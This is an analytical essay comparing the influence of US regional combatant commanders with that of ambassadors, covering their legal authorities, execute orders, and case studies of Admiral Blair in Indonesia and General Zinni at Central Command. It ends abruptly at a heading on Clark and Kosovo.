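# US Regional Military Commanders as Proconsuls: The Evidence on Their Political and Diplomatic Influence

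## Regional commanders, ambassadors and the comparison with proconsuls

The United States divides most of the world into regions and puts one four-star general or admiral in charge of its forces in each. It also posts an ambassador to nearly every country in those regions. By law, the State Department leads on foreign policy, while the commanders prepare for and fight wars. But since the 1990s, reporters, diplomats and scholars have argued that the commanders have more influence abroad than the diplomats, and have compared the commanders to proconsuls, the officials who governed Rome's provinces and commanded the troops there.

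### The regional commander

A regional commander heads a combatant command, a military headquarters that directs forces from several services. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines a "unified combatant command", the legal term, as one with broad, continuing missions and forces from at least two of the three military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force). The President establishes these commands. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, reviews their missions and boundaries at least every two years, and the President approves the result in a classified document, the Unified Command Plan. In official texts, a regional commander is called a "geographic combatant commander". Until October 2002 the title was "commander in chief", or CINC, pronounced "sink".

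The Defense Department, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, has eleven such commands. Four work worldwide: Strategic Command (which handles nuclear deterrence), Special Operations Command, Transportation Command and Cyber Command. The other seven have regions, with roughly the boundaries that analysts give in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a guide written for Congress:

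| Command | Region |
|---|---|
| Africa Command | Africa except Egypt; part of the Indian Ocean |
| Central Command | Egypt, West Asia and Central Asia; part of the Indian Ocean |
| European Command | Europe; parts of the Arctic and Atlantic |
| Northern Command | The United States itself; military relations with Canada and Mexico |
| Pacific Command | The Pacific, Australia and most of Asia; parts of the Indian Ocean |
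| Southern Command | Central America, South America and the Caribbean |
| Space Command | Everything from 100 kilometres above sea level |

Space Command has no foreign capitals in its region, and Northern Command's main job is to defend the United States, so the argument about proconsuls mostly concerns the other five regional commands. The largest is Pacific Command, which was called Indo-Pacific Command from 2018 until June 2026, when it announced the return of its old name (U.S. Pacific Command, 2026). It has about 375,000 military and civilian personnel, and its region covers 38 countries and territories and about 52% of the Earth's surface, according to Army Recognition's *US Department of War renames US Indo-Pacific Command back to US Pacific* (2026).

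The list of commands changes from time to time. In 2025 officials discussed cutting the total to six (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports the September 2026 announcement of a twelfth command, which is to work on autonomous and robotic systems across the services. Its planned start is late 2027, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026).

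Unless the President directs otherwise, a regional commander has only two superiors in his chain of command, both civilians. Under the U.S. Code, the chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary directly to the commander. The President may send messages through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the Chairman cannot give a commander orders on his own authority.

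That position owes much to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Rivalry between the services had damaged several operations, including the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 and the invasion of Grenada in 1983. *The Unified Combatant Command System* (Inamete, 2022) recounts that the Americans won in Grenada, but the services barely communicated with one another and took needless casualties. The Act removed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, from the operational chain of command and stopped the services from moving forces in and out of a regional command without approval. It also gave each commander "authoritative direction" over operations, joint training and logistics, and a say in who serves directly under him. Senator John McCain said at the opening of a 2015 hearing that the Act had strengthened commanders "at the expense of the services",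 and asked whether that had gone too far or not far enough (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Increasing Effectiveness of Military Operations*, 2017).

The services kept the work of recruiting, training and equipping, and under the U.S. Code the military departments are still responsible for the administration and support of the forces they assign. This makes them force providers, while the combatant commands are force employers. The Navy, for instance, buys a destroyer and trains and pays its crew. Once the Navy has assigned the ship to Pacific Command, on the Defense Secretary's instructions, the commander in Hawaii decides where it sails and what it does there. Special Operations Command is an exception because it both develops special forces and employs them. But the division generally holds, so a foreign government that wants a ship to visit or stay away has to deal with the combatant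 command.

Such dealings take up much of a commander's time, because most countries in most regions are at peace with the United States. In peacetime a regional headquarters runs security cooperation, which covers training, equipment, exercises and other dealings with foreign militaries. It also needs access to ports and airfields and permission to fly over, which only foreign governments can grant. McCain said at the same hearing that much of the fighting had passed to joint task forces, which the department often sets up for a particular crisis, while the standing commands had acquired "very important peacetime diplomatic functions". He was looking for headquarters to shrink or merge, and did not mean this as praise. Norton Schwartz, a former Air Force chief of staff who had also run Transportation Command, told the committee that attempts to give civilian agencies a bigger part in the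 commands had distracted the commands from operations.

### The ambassador

An ambassador represents the President in one country, puts American positions to the host government, reports home on what that government is doing, and supervises the American officials who work there, many of whom come from departments other than State. The official term, chief of mission, also covers the chargé d'affaires who takes over when the ambassador is away. Much of the job is management. The FSI Transition Center's *Overview of a U.S. Mission*, a training text for American staff going abroad, describes a "country team" made up of the heads of the embassy's State Department sections and of every other agency at the post. The ambassador runs the mission through this team, and a deputy handles the daily business. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Diplomatic Missions* lists coordinating all these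 agencies among an ambassador's key responsibilities.

Congress has given chiefs of mission "full responsibility" for executive branch employees in their countries. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State* (2025) lists two exceptions: correspondents of the government broadcaster Voice of America and employees under an American area military commander. In Japan or South Korea, the second exception covers far more people than the embassy employs.

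The State Department's regional offices are in Washington. Six regional bureaus, together with a bureau for international organisations, oversee 279 posts abroad, 175 of them embassies. An assistant secretary leads each regional bureau and, in the Congressional Research Service's wording, supports the chiefs of mission in the area. In 2010 the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, called the bureaus "merely support staff for the embassies" and argued that if the Defense Department copied the arrangement, European Command would answer to the individual American bases in Europe. That understates the bureaus' role, since they draft many of the instructions that ambassadors receive and gained responsibilities in a 2025 reorganisation. The think tank also pointed out that an assistant secretary reports to an under secretary, who reports to the Secretary of State, whereas a regional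 commander reports directly to the Secretary of Defense.

The United States has ambassadors to NATO and the African Union, but they deal with those organisations and have no authority over US embassies in the member countries. Robert Pope, an Air Force colonel who worked on security cooperation at Central Command, concluded that only the Defense Department has an effective presence between Washington and the individual embassies. *US Interagency Regional Foreign Policy Implementation* (Pope 2014) gives several reasons why this regional level matters. Officials in Washington cannot supervise every activity around the globe from day to day, and an embassy cannot move resources to a neighbouring country or make sure that American messages in the two places agree. Smuggling networks, terrorist groups and the work of the more than 800 intergovernmental organisations that Pope counts also cross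 borders. He proposed a regional headquarters under the State Department, with authority over both the embassies and the combatant command. Pope was arguing for a reform, but it would have put his own command under diplomats, which makes his account of the imbalance easier to credit.

A commander answers to the Secretary of Defense and an ambassador works through the Secretary of State, so the lowest official who can give orders to both is the President. Presidents have little time for disputes over matters such as a training exercise. If the commander and the ambassador cannot agree, their departments have to negotiate in Washington.

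### What critics mean by "proconsul"

Dana Priest of *The Washington Post* compared the commanders to proconsuls in a series of articles in 2000, and Hansen (2007) starts from her comparison in *America's Viceroys*, a review of Derek Reveron's book of the same title. A Roman proconsul governed a region and commanded its forces. The parallel does not hold literally, because no regional commander governs a province, collects its taxes or judges its inhabitants. Some do not live abroad, since Central Command and Southern Command both have their headquarters in Florida.

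In this debate, "proconsul" refers more loosely to an official far from the capital who holds military command and also makes policy. Carnes Lord has written a history of such officials from Rome to the present. Regional commanders hold military command, and even those in Florida work at some distance from daily supervision, but people dispute whether they make policy. A commander who trains a foreign battalion because Washington told him to is carrying out policy. If he chooses which of a dozen armies gets the training, he is shaping it, and if he promises a foreign president something that nobody in Washington has agreed to, he is making it. Critics worry about these choices and promises, which are hard to see from outside because they look so much like ordinary military business.

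The critics also disagree about who is to blame. Some describe officers seeking power, while in Pope's account the commanders took the lead in regional activities because no civilian organisation was there to do so. Commanders could come to overshadow ambassadors in either case, so evidence that they do is not enough to show which explanation is right.

### Access, resources and prevailing

The claim that commanders "outweigh" diplomats runs together three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

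Access concerns whether foreign leaders turn to the ambassador or the commander, including whom a president calls in a crisis, who gets a meeting, and how soon. Testimony about access is plentiful because reporters can observe it and retired officials like to recall it, but it is easy to misread. A four-star officer who visits twice a year may get a palace dinner because the visit is rare, while the ambassador, who lives in the city, settles more business by phone.

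Resources are the money, equipment, training, aircraft, staff and invitations that each side can offer. They can be counted, which makes them attractive as evidence, but the person who hands something over is not always the one who decided to give it. Tom Countryman, then an assistant secretary of state, complained in his foreword to Pope's book that few recipients of American military aid knew it came from the State Department's budget, because the regional commander delivered it "with high visibility". Countryman was defending his own department, but if he was right, a commander can get the credit for money that diplomats control, and perhaps the influence that comes with it.

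Prevailing means getting one's way when the commander and the diplomat disagree. It is closest to what most people mean by power, but it has the least evidence, because showing it requires knowing what the commander wanted, what the diplomat wanted, and what the government then did. Most disagreements never become public. An ambassador who expects to lose may not even object, so a count of open disputes will miss some of the commander's influence. A commander may also appear to prevail only because the White House already held the same view.

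All three comparisons depend on choosing the right counterpart for the commander. An officer whose region spans 38 countries and territories will naturally have more staff and aircraft than any one ambassador. It is fairer to compare him with the assistant secretary for the region, or with all the embassies there combined.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose an island republic lets American military aircraft use its one long runway. Its president sees the American ambassador most weeks, since she lives a mile from the palace and can help him get an appointment at the White House. The regional commander visits only twice a year, but he brings patrol boats, a radar and an annual exercise, worth ten times what the embassy has to spend. Then the republic's army fires on a crowd of protesters. The ambassador wants the exercise cancelled. The commander wants it to go ahead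 because he fears losing the runway. The State and Defense Departments argue over it in Washington, and the White House cancels the exercise. The ambassador had better access and prevailed, although the commander had far more to offer.

If the White House had let the exercise go ahead, the commander would have prevailed without any change to anyone's calendar or budget. Or suppose that the army chief, who once trained at an American staff college, seizes power the following year. He calls the commander and ignores the ambassador. But American law cuts off most aid to a government that comes to power in a coup, so deliveries of the boats and radar stop, and the commander has access to the new ruler but very little to offer him.

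## What law and standing orders give commanders and ambassadors

Congress defined the ambassador's powers in the Foreign Service Act of 1980 and most of the commander's in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Neither Act puts one above the other. Presidents have since added some detail in letters of instruction to ambassadors and execute orders to commanders.

### The ambassador's authority and its exception

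Section 207 of the Foreign Service Act gives the ambassador authority over executive-branch employees and requires them to follow the ambassador's directives. It exempts anyone "under the command of a United States area military commander", an older term for a regional commander. In 2002 Congress added another exception, for Voice of America correspondents, so that ambassadors could not interfere with their choice of news.

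Some military personnel work under the ambassador, including the Marines who guard the embassy, the defence attaché and the officers who run military aid programmes from the embassy, as the Congressional Research Service explained in 2014. The military exception applies to a soldier in the same city who takes his orders from the regional commander.

The military exception frees the commander's troops from the ambassador's orders, but a separate rule in section 207 requires every agency to keep the ambassador "fully and currently informed" of what its employees are doing in the country. Congress attached no military exception to that rule, and the Congressional Research Service reads it as binding on regional commanders. So a commander may not need the ambassador's permission for an operation, but he must tell the ambassador about it.

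Ambassadors also control staffing and entry. Since 1982, a presidential directive has required every agency to get the ambassador's approval before changing the size, make-up or mandate of its staff at the embassy. Government personnel also need "country clearance" from the ambassador before they enter on official travel. The State Department's current manual, *Post Organization* (2026), lets the ambassador refuse clearance or attach conditions to it.

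The same manual makes the embassy the usual channel for all official contact with the host government, and it lists getting permission for American naval visits among the ambassador's tasks. Under these rules, a regional commander who wants to see a president should arrange it through the embassy. But the manual is the State Department's own, and the department cannot discipline a commander who telephones a defence minister directly.

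### The President's letter

Most presidents since the early 1960s have also sent each ambassador a letter of instruction. The State Department gives the letter more weight than the Act, arguing that an ambassador's authority comes from the President's constitutional power over foreign affairs. The letter and the Act match on the main points, including the exception for troops under a regional commander.

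The practice of presidents sending ambassadors a letter on their authority most likely began with John F. Kennedy, who wrote to them on 29 May 1961, though sources differ. Armed Forces Journal's *Who's in charge?* (2009) called it a "Kennedy-era decision". In the same issue, *Defining lines of authority* (2009), by Charles Ray, a former ambassador to Cambodia, dated it to Dwight Eisenhower but gave no source for an earlier letter. The Congressional Research Service does not date the first letter, but its history shows that Harry Truman and Eisenhower used executive orders. Truman told ambassadors in 1952 to coordinate the agencies that were handing out aid, and Eisenhower extended this to all agencies in 1960. Eisenhower's budget office also drafted a presidential memorandum on ambassadors' powers that year, but Morris's *Draft Presidential Memorandum* (1960) is addressed to the heads of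 departments and agencies. The practice lapsed for a time after Kennedy because Lyndon Johnson never sent a letter, according to the editorial notes to Crockett's *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Administration (Crockett)*.

William Crockett, who wrote that memorandum for the Johnson White House, thought Kennedy had turned the ambassador from the chairman of the country team into the person in charge of it. The *Letter to the Honorable Ambassador from John F. Kennedy* (1961) allowed other agencies to appeal to Washington against an ambassador's decision, but they had to obey it in the meantime. It also let ambassadors send home any member of the mission.

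Kennedy did not extend this to the regional commander's forces. He told ambassadors that they were "not in the line of military command". If they thought military activities might damage relations with the host country, they were to raise their concerns with the commander and, if necessary, ask a higher authority to decide. In a second, more secret letter, he made a similar exception for covert intelligence work. Ambassadors would know its aims but would not supervise it in detail, and the intelligence officer in charge had to pass their objections to Washington word for word.

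Kennedy's ambassadors could ask for a ruling in a dispute. Later presidents kept the exception for troops but changed this procedure. George W. Bush's letter, which appears in the State Department's *Authority, Responsibility, and Organization* (2003), told the ambassador and the commander to keep each other informed and to settle their differences locally if they could. If they couldn't, the ambassador was to report to the Secretary of State, and the commander, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to the Secretary of Defense. George H. W. Bush and Barack Obama also sent unresolved differences to the two secretaries. Ray objected that the result depends too much on the secretaries' personalities and on which of them has more influence.

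The letter is useful to an ambassador only if other agencies take it seriously. In *Authorities and Responsibilities of United States Chiefs of Mission*, Bush (1990) told department heads to circulate his letter to their staffs at home and abroad. One former ambassador, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2007), advised new ambassadors to hand everyone a copy at their first country team meeting. Crockett had warned that officials would compare any new letter with the old ones and treat an omission as a retreat. This may be one reason successive presidents have used similar wording.

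### The commander's authority

Title 10 of the U.S. Code places all American forces operating in a command's region under its commander, unless the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise. A battalion that flies in from Texas therefore normally falls within the Foreign Service Act's exception when it arrives.

Goldwater-Nichols gave the commander authority over operations, joint training and logistics. He can also organise his forces as he thinks necessary, decide how to employ them and set the chain of command beneath him. He can suspend officers from duty and convene courts-martial. If he thinks he has too little authority to command effectively, he has to tell the Secretary of Defense, who has a legal duty to make sure he has enough.

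None of these powers extends to an embassy's staff or entitles the commander to set policy towards a foreign government. But he has much more control over his own organisation than an ambassador has over an embassy. An ambassador directs people from Agriculture, Justice or Commerce whose careers depend on their own departments, and those departments can appeal against the ambassador's instructions, whereas a commander's subordinates have no other department to appeal to during an operation.

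Special operations forces abroad normally work under the regional commander, but the President or the Secretary of Defense can put a mission directly under Special Operations Command. In those cases neither the ambassador nor the regional commander is in charge, and the Congressional Research Service expects the President's directive to define the ambassador's role.

### An attaché, a training team and a combat unit

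Suppose that a defence attaché, a visiting training team and a combat unit are all in the same country, and that the regional commander sent the team and the unit. The host government can tell any of them to leave. On the American side, authority over them divides as follows:

| | Who gives the orders | Who can order them out | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence attaché | The ambassador, although the Defense Department also assigns him work | The ambassador | Officials in Washington, on appeal; the ambassador's decision stands until they reply |
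| Training team | The regional commander | The regional commander or his superiors | The commander and the ambassador if they can, then the two secretaries, then the President |
| Combat unit | The regional commander | The regional commander or his superiors | The same people as for the training team |

The ambassador has the most control over the training team before it arrives, because he can refuse it clearance or set conditions. Once it is in the country, the Foreign Service Act gives him no power to send it home, so he has to persuade the commander or ask the Secretary of State to take the matter up. He has more say in some programmes, where Congress or the Defense Department requires his consent or consultation. Trainers who belong to the embassy's own military aid office come under the ambassador, as the attaché does.

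A combat unit is in the same legal position as the visiting team, but an ambassador will find it harder to keep out, because it usually arrives on the orders of the President or the Secretary of Defense. Its arrival does not end the ambassador's authority over everyone else. American ambassadors ran their missions in Iraq and Afghanistan during the fighting. In 2004, George W. Bush assigned the Secretary of State to supervise all assistance to Iraq, and the head of Central Command to direct the training and equipping of Iraqi forces "with the policy guidance of the Chief of Mission". A president can thus give an ambassador a say in military work that the Foreign Service Act would leave to the commander.

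Under a 1997 agreement between the State and Defense Departments, the ambassador and the commander decide which of them is responsible for the security of which Defense Department personnel in each country. This division can differ from the chain of command, so an attaché may take orders from the ambassador but rely on the commander for protection.

In practice, people disagree about where the exception begins and ends. Ray recalled a joint exercise in Thailand, when he was acting head of the American consulate in Chiang Mai. After some off-duty American servicemen got into a bar fight, their commander decided to put uniformed patrols on the city's streets. Ray told him he had no authority to do so, because the troops were under civilian authority except when they were taking part in the exercise. The commander accepted this only after the ambassador stepped in. Ray had good diplomatic reasons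 for keeping American patrols off a Thai street, but his legal case was weaker than he suggested, because the Foreign Service Act does not distinguish between soldiers on and off duty.

Ray had clearer authority in Sierra Leone in 1996, where he was in charge of the embassy while American forces used the country as a base for evacuating people from Liberia. Such evacuations take place under the embassy's authority. A Marine officer wanted his helicopter crews to practice gunnery along an uninhabited stretch of coast. Ray refused because Sierra Leone was in a civil war, and both the government and the rebels might have misread the shooting.

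Ray prevailed both times, but he thought a less experienced diplomat might have struggled in Sierra Leone. He had served twenty years in the military and was working at the Defense Department when he wrote, so he was unlikely to be hostile to soldiers. Still, both accounts rest on his memory, and the officers involved have not given their side.

### Standing execute orders

A commander who has command of forces still needs a mission for them, and for many operations it comes in an execute order, or EXORD. The Secretary of Defense issues the order on the President's behalf, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff passes it on. FAS's *U.S. Military Given Secret "Execute Order" on Cyber Operations* (2014) explains that an execute order starts an operation, unlike a plan, which only prepares for one.

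*Ode To The EXORD* (Auchenbach, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how the Defense Department uses these orders. A typical order describes the situation, states the mission and its purpose, names the responsible commander, and lists what he must and must not do. Some cover a single task, such as evacuating an embassy or returning a Guantánamo detainee to his own country. Others cover work with no obvious end, such as missile defence or a counterterrorism campaign.

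An open-ended order can sustain a commander's mission for years. Suppose a president orders a commander to help a friendly government fight an insurgent group, without setting an end date. The commander writes his own operational order based on the president's, and his units follow that without having to read the original. Four years later, the group has split in two, and the United States has a new President and a new Secretary of Defense. Unless one of them changes or cancels the original order, the commander still has his mission and can cite the order when he asks for more troops.

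Auchenbach found that nobody revises such orders partly because military leaders fear that reopening one will lead civilians to take away some of their authority, and partly because staff sometimes have trouble finding out which version is current. As a result, some counterterrorism authorities stayed in force after the enemy had changed, and some cyber authorities did so after the command structure had changed. Commanders can gain power over policy without having to seek it, because outdated orders, she argues, can leave them to make strategic decisions without enough civilian guidance.

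Civilians are partly responsible too. Former Pentagon officials described attempts in several administrations to avoid putting spoken orders in writing, sometimes to escape scrutiny by Congress. The White House can also hold a commander back without rewriting his order. It has sometimes refused to let an operation go ahead until several agencies had reviewed the detailed concept, a practice officials nicknamed "policy by CONOP" (concept of operations). This gave civilians control over individual operations, but it could make the military miss a brief chance to act. Some people in the Defense Department responded by seeking broader authorities, which commanders could then interpret generously.

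Auchenbach proposes that the Secretary of Defense review every execute order once a year, individually and as a group, to see whether the missions still fit the strategy and the forces available. Orders for crises would carry a sunset clause, so that a mission would end on a set date unless the Secretary extended it. Each order would include criteria for judging whether the mission was working, and a major change in the situation would be grounds for revising the order. She also wants broad worldwide authorities tied to particular missions or threats, and better data systems to track them.

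The sunset clause would do the most to restore civilian involvement, because an order would lapse if nobody acted, whereas now it generally continues. The annual review could more easily become a formality, and the last two administrations before her study had already carried out reviews of some kind.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from counting the execute orders that have outlived their purpose, and Auchenbach relies partly on unnamed officials, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. One classified order on cyber operations, issued in June 2013, became known only because the Air Force mentioned it in an instruction the following March. Auchenbach focuses on the strain on American forces and writes little about diplomats. She also notes that most of the military's activity to deter enemies and shape conditions in peacetime falls outside execute orders. The orders can help explain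 how a counterterrorism campaign outlasts the decision that began it, but they explain little about commanders' access to presidents.

### What the law leaves to the commander

The legal texts define each officer's powers but don't record whether he uses them. Crockett admitted in the 1960s that the State Department had trouble getting some ambassadors to use their full authority. Four decades later, Edward Peck, a former ambassador cited by the Congressional Research Service, complained that ambassadors could not count on the department's support when another agency disagreed with them. An ambassador who expects no support from Washington may grant a clearance that he has the right to refuse.

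No statute puts a commander above an ambassador, and a commander has no legal right to give orders to an embassy's staff. But each ambassador's authority under the Foreign Service Act stops at the country's border, while Title 10 gives the commander forces across a whole region. Congress has not created the kind of regional civilian headquarters that Pope proposed.

Ray used the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as an example. He did not know whether a commander who needed to move relief forces across several borders had to get approval from each ambassador along the route or could decide for himself. He wanted the President to define the military exception more clearly, and the Armed Forces Journal reported that he wanted a new letter to go to the commanders as well as the ambassadors. Without such an instruction, each ambassador can speak for one country's part of the relief effort, while the commander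 is the only American official in the region with authority over the ships and aircraft in all the affected countries.

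## Reporting and first-hand testimony since the 1990s

Because laws and orders set out only what a commander may do, people in this debate have relied on reporters who travelled with commanders and officials who worked beside them to learn what commanders actually do when they meet foreign presidents. The most influential reporter has been Dana Priest, with her three-part *Washington Post* series of September 2000 and her 2003 book, *The Mission*. Others had noticed commanders acting as diplomats before Priest turned the observation into an argument about who runs American foreign policy. Deseret News' *Clarity Is Watchword for Gulf Commander* (1998), for instance, presented General Anthony Zinni of Central Command as a skilful diplomat.

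### Dana Priest's series and book

Priest concentrated on four commanders from 1998 to 2002: Zinni, General Wesley Clark of European Command, Admiral Dennis Blair of Pacific Command and General Charles Wilhelm of Southern Command. She also went out with troops in their regions, including Special Forces in Colombia, trainers in Nigeria and peacekeepers in the Balkans.

She found that the commanders could reach foreign leaders far more easily than most diplomats. James Fallows, who reviewed the book for the Washington Monthly, pointed out that the Secretary of State was the only American diplomat with an aircraft always available. Other diplomats flew commercial or asked the military for a spare seat. Each regional commander had a long-distance aircraft and a fleet of helicopters, and some travelled with up to 35 officers and senior sergeants.

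Priest also thought that command boundaries affected how Washington saw a country. The Central Asian republics first came under European Command, which encouraged them to look towards Europe and away from Russia. They later moved to Central Command, where the main concern was Islamic extremism. But the President and the Secretary of Defense approved that move because they already saw extremism as a threat, so the policy may have led to the new boundary rather than resulted from it.

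Her main conclusion was that under President Clinton the military had overtaken civilian leaders "in resources and influence around the world", without public debate. In a passage quoted in *Taking the Lead*, O'Hanlon's (2003) review of the book, she blamed Congress, the White House and the State Department for failing to come up with better programmes, and Pentagon leaders for giving too little thought to the places where they sent troops. She did not accuse the officers of seizing power.

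Part of Priest's evidence was financial. The commanders' headquarters had more than doubled from their Cold War size while Congress cut spending on diplomacy, and the headquarters' combined budget was $380 million a year. A reviewer for the Hoover Institution (2003) replied that this was about a tenth of one percent of the Defense Department's budget. Such a small share is a good reason to doubt that the commanders had much power inside the Pentagon, but Priest was comparing them with diplomats, who had much less to spend.

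Priest argued that Congress had lost track of what American forces were doing abroad. Her best example was Indonesia, where the army had a long record of killing and torturing opponents of the government. In 1992 Congress stopped funding Indonesian officers' attendance at American military courses. Priest reported in *Standing Up to State and Congress* (2000), the last part of her series, that American special forces kept training Indonesia's special forces under a different programme, in skills that included sniper tactics and crowd control. This example counts against O'Hanlon's view that the commanders' work was rarely hidden from Congress in any way that mattered. It is weaker evidence about the commanders themselves, because Priest attributed the workaround to the Pentagon as a whole.

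Priest's reporting shows in detail how a commander gets access to foreign leaders, but not how common such access is. Fallows called the commanders of those years "an unusually interesting group of people". Zinni rode camels and went on falcon hunts with Saudi royalty, while his successor, Tommy Franks, was "deliberately bland". Priest might have written a different book if she had followed four men like Franks. The Hoover reviewer also wondered whether the close access the generals gave her had dazzled her. Finding out how typical her commanders were requires broader evidence, such as a 2006 Senate survey of embassies or Ian Campbell's later test of her claim.

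### Blair and Indonesia

Priest travelled with Blair and also interviewed the ambassador who opposed him, so both sides of this dispute are on record.

In April 1999 militias backed by the Indonesian army were attacking people in East Timor who wanted independence. The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the White House, sent Blair to warn General Wiranto, the head of the Indonesian armed forces, to stop the violence. Blair was friendly instead. According to officials who had reviewed a cable about the trip, he invited Wiranto to a seminar in Hawaii, promised training in crowd control and said he would work to restore the officer courses that Congress had stopped.

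The State Department found this unacceptable and told the ambassador, Stapleton Roy, that it had to be reversed, according to The Nation's *US Complicity in Timor*. The diplomats got Blair to speak to Wiranto again, by telephone on 18 April, but The Nation reported that Blair again did not tell him to shut the militias down.

The East Timorese voted for independence on 30 August, and the militias responded by killing thousands of people. The White House then used Blair's access to Wiranto to deliver its own message. It sent him back, this time to say that the United States was cutting military ties and that Indonesia must let in peacekeepers. The State Department's *CINCPAC Meeting with General Wiranto* (1999), a declassified cable from Roy, describes a private forty-minute meeting. Blair spoke "as a friend", left two pages of prepared talking points and briefed the ambassador before he flew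 out.

Blair's experience also casts doubt on the argument, often made by supporters of military training, that the friendships it creates give American officers people to call in a crisis. Blair admitted to Priest that neither he nor his staff had contacted any American-trained Indonesian officers to try to stop the violence as it built up. He said it was "fairly rare" for relationships from the courses to help in this way. Indonesia's human rights commission later named 15 officers over alleged crimes in East Timor, and five of them had taken the courses.

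The dispute with the ambassador was over a visit Blair wanted to make to Jakarta in April 2000. Congress had set conditions for restoring military ties: Indonesia had to prosecute the people responsible, let refugees go home, prevent militia raids and cooperate with UN peacekeepers. Blair wanted to begin repairing relations because he feared that the Indonesian military would otherwise turn away from the United States for good. Robert Gelbard, by then the ambassador, thought it was too early and took the unusual step of cabling his objections to Washington. He did not want the Americans to "seem more eager than they are". The American defence attaché in Jakarta also advised Blair to postpone the trip.

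The decision went to the deputies committee, where senior officials from the State and Defense Departments and other agencies settle disputes on the National Security Council's behalf. The State Department opposed the visit, while the Joint Staff and the Defense Secretary's top civilian staff supported it. The committee sided with Blair but told him to make clear what Indonesia had to do before ties could resume. Blair prevailed over the ambassador, but he needed Washington's permission and the support of civilians in his own department.

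Gelbard still had a good deal of control over the visit. He revised Blair's schedule, ruled out a meeting with Indonesia's civilian defence minister and went with Blair to see the military leaders. Blair surprised Gelbard by telling the leaders that the army had "committed reprehensible acts" and would have to hold trials. The two then agreed on a plan to resume contact with the navy, air force and marines, but not with the army until it had made more progress. The deputies committee approved the plan in May. By the end of the summer, Washington had put the plan on hold because army-backed violence had increased, although it allowed a sale of aircraft parts. *Indonesian U.S. Military Ties* reports that Blair was still pressing for closer ties in 2001.

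Blair had his own idea that Asian countries should hold exercises together and form what he called "security communities". The State and Defense Departments opposed it at first. When his staff told him about the opposition, he answered "Got it" and carried on, and by the time Priest was writing, American policy had begun to reflect the idea. This fits the description of a proconsul better than the Jakarta trip does, because Blair did not wait for Washington to agree. Priest tells the story only briefly and does not record whether anyone ordered Blair to stop.

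### Zinni at Central Command

By the 1990s the head of Central Command was "the most powerful American abroad", according to a New York Review of Books essay on the memoir of General Anthony Zinni, who held the post. Zinni had exceptional access to the region's leaders. He recalled in *General Anthony C. Zinni* (2008), an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, that he spent more than 70% of his time in the region, although his headquarters was in Florida. The United States had no equivalent of NATO in the Gulf, only separate arrangements with each government, and Zinni thought these would decay unless he kept up personal relationships with the leaders.

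Zinni praised the ambassadors in his region and said that relations between the military and the State Department were "superb", but he complained that he had to deal with four of the department's regional bureaus because their boundaries did not match his. He also told Priest that commanders "already have" political authority, although many civilian officials would not want to give it to them.

Pakistan is the best test of that remark. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Clinton sent Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, to persuade Pakistan not to do the same. Dawn's *Sharif govt refused to receive US N-delegation* reports that Zinni was ordered to go with him because he was friendly with several Pakistani generals. Pakistan tested its weapons anyway.

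Zinni had more success in 1999, when Pakistani forces had crossed into the Indian-held part of Kashmir near Kargil. He went to Pakistan to press for a withdrawal. By his account, reported in Dawn's *Zinni's book throws light on Kargil withdrawal*, the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, encouraged Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to listen to him, and Sharif eventually ordered the troops back. But Sharif also wanted a meeting with Clinton to save face, and no general could grant one on his own authority. In The Friday Times' *Revisiting the Kargil Misadventure*, the American ambassador at the time counted himself among the main people negotiating with Pakistan, but added that ambassadors sometimes do not know who else in Washington is telephoning their counterparts.

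That October Musharraf, whom Zinni knew well, overthrew Sharif. The Clinton administration kept its distance from the new government. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the coup made it impossible "to carry on business as usual", and Clinton had the ambassador urge a return to civilian rule, as the Belfer Center's *Friend All Seasons* recounts. Zinni wanted to keep up ties with the Pakistani military. He thought the restrictions punished officers the United States would need later.

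Jordan had uncovered a plot to attack American tourists at the turn of the millennium, and the plot's leaders appeared to be operating from Peshawar, in Pakistan. Officials in Washington asked Zinni to go to Musharraf to have the suspects arrested and to obtain computer discs. Zinni complained that afterwards "we blew them off". His civilian superiors wanted to use his access to Musharraf, but he could not get them to change their policy towards Pakistan. They changed it only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Zinni had already retired.

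Zinni also had little success when he tried to shape policy on Iraq. He proposed a six-point programme to Defense Secretary William Cohen to shift emphasis from Saddam Hussein to the rest of the region. According to *Chapter One* of *Battle Ready*, his memoir with the novelist Tom Clancy, he got a polite hearing and was then told to stay out of policy and stick to carrying it out. The New York Review essay connects the same rebuke with a press conference in October 1998, where Zinni mocked a plan for Iraqi exiles to overthrow Saddam with American help. He called it "the Bay of Goats", after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Cohen may have delivered the rebuke twice, or one of the accounts may have the wrong occasion.

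The exiles did not get their American-backed uprising while Zinni was in command. Clinton and Congress had agreed on $97 million for Iraqi opposition groups, but the money was delayed, according to *Who Is Anthony Zinni?*, a critical article in the Washington Examiner. Zinni's opposition may have contributed to the delay, but the article does not establish this. The senators who supported the exiles could not easily punish a serving general for his remarks, so they blocked the nomination of his political adviser, the diplomat Larry Pope, as ambassador to Kuwait.

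In several other disputes, Zinni was on the same side as an ambassador. About six months before al-Qaeda bombed the American embassy in Nairobi in 1998, Prudence Bushnell, the ambassador to Kenya, asked for his help because she could not get the State Department to act on the building's poor security. Zinni wrote to the Secretary of State and offered a security assessment. By his account, the reply was that it was none of his business. After the bombing he sent troops to protect the embassy's temporary offices, and many in the Pentagon wanted to pull them out. Zinni refused, in effect daring his superiors to fire him, and they gave way, though this dispute, unlike the one with the State Department, concerned his own forces.

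### Clark and Kosovo

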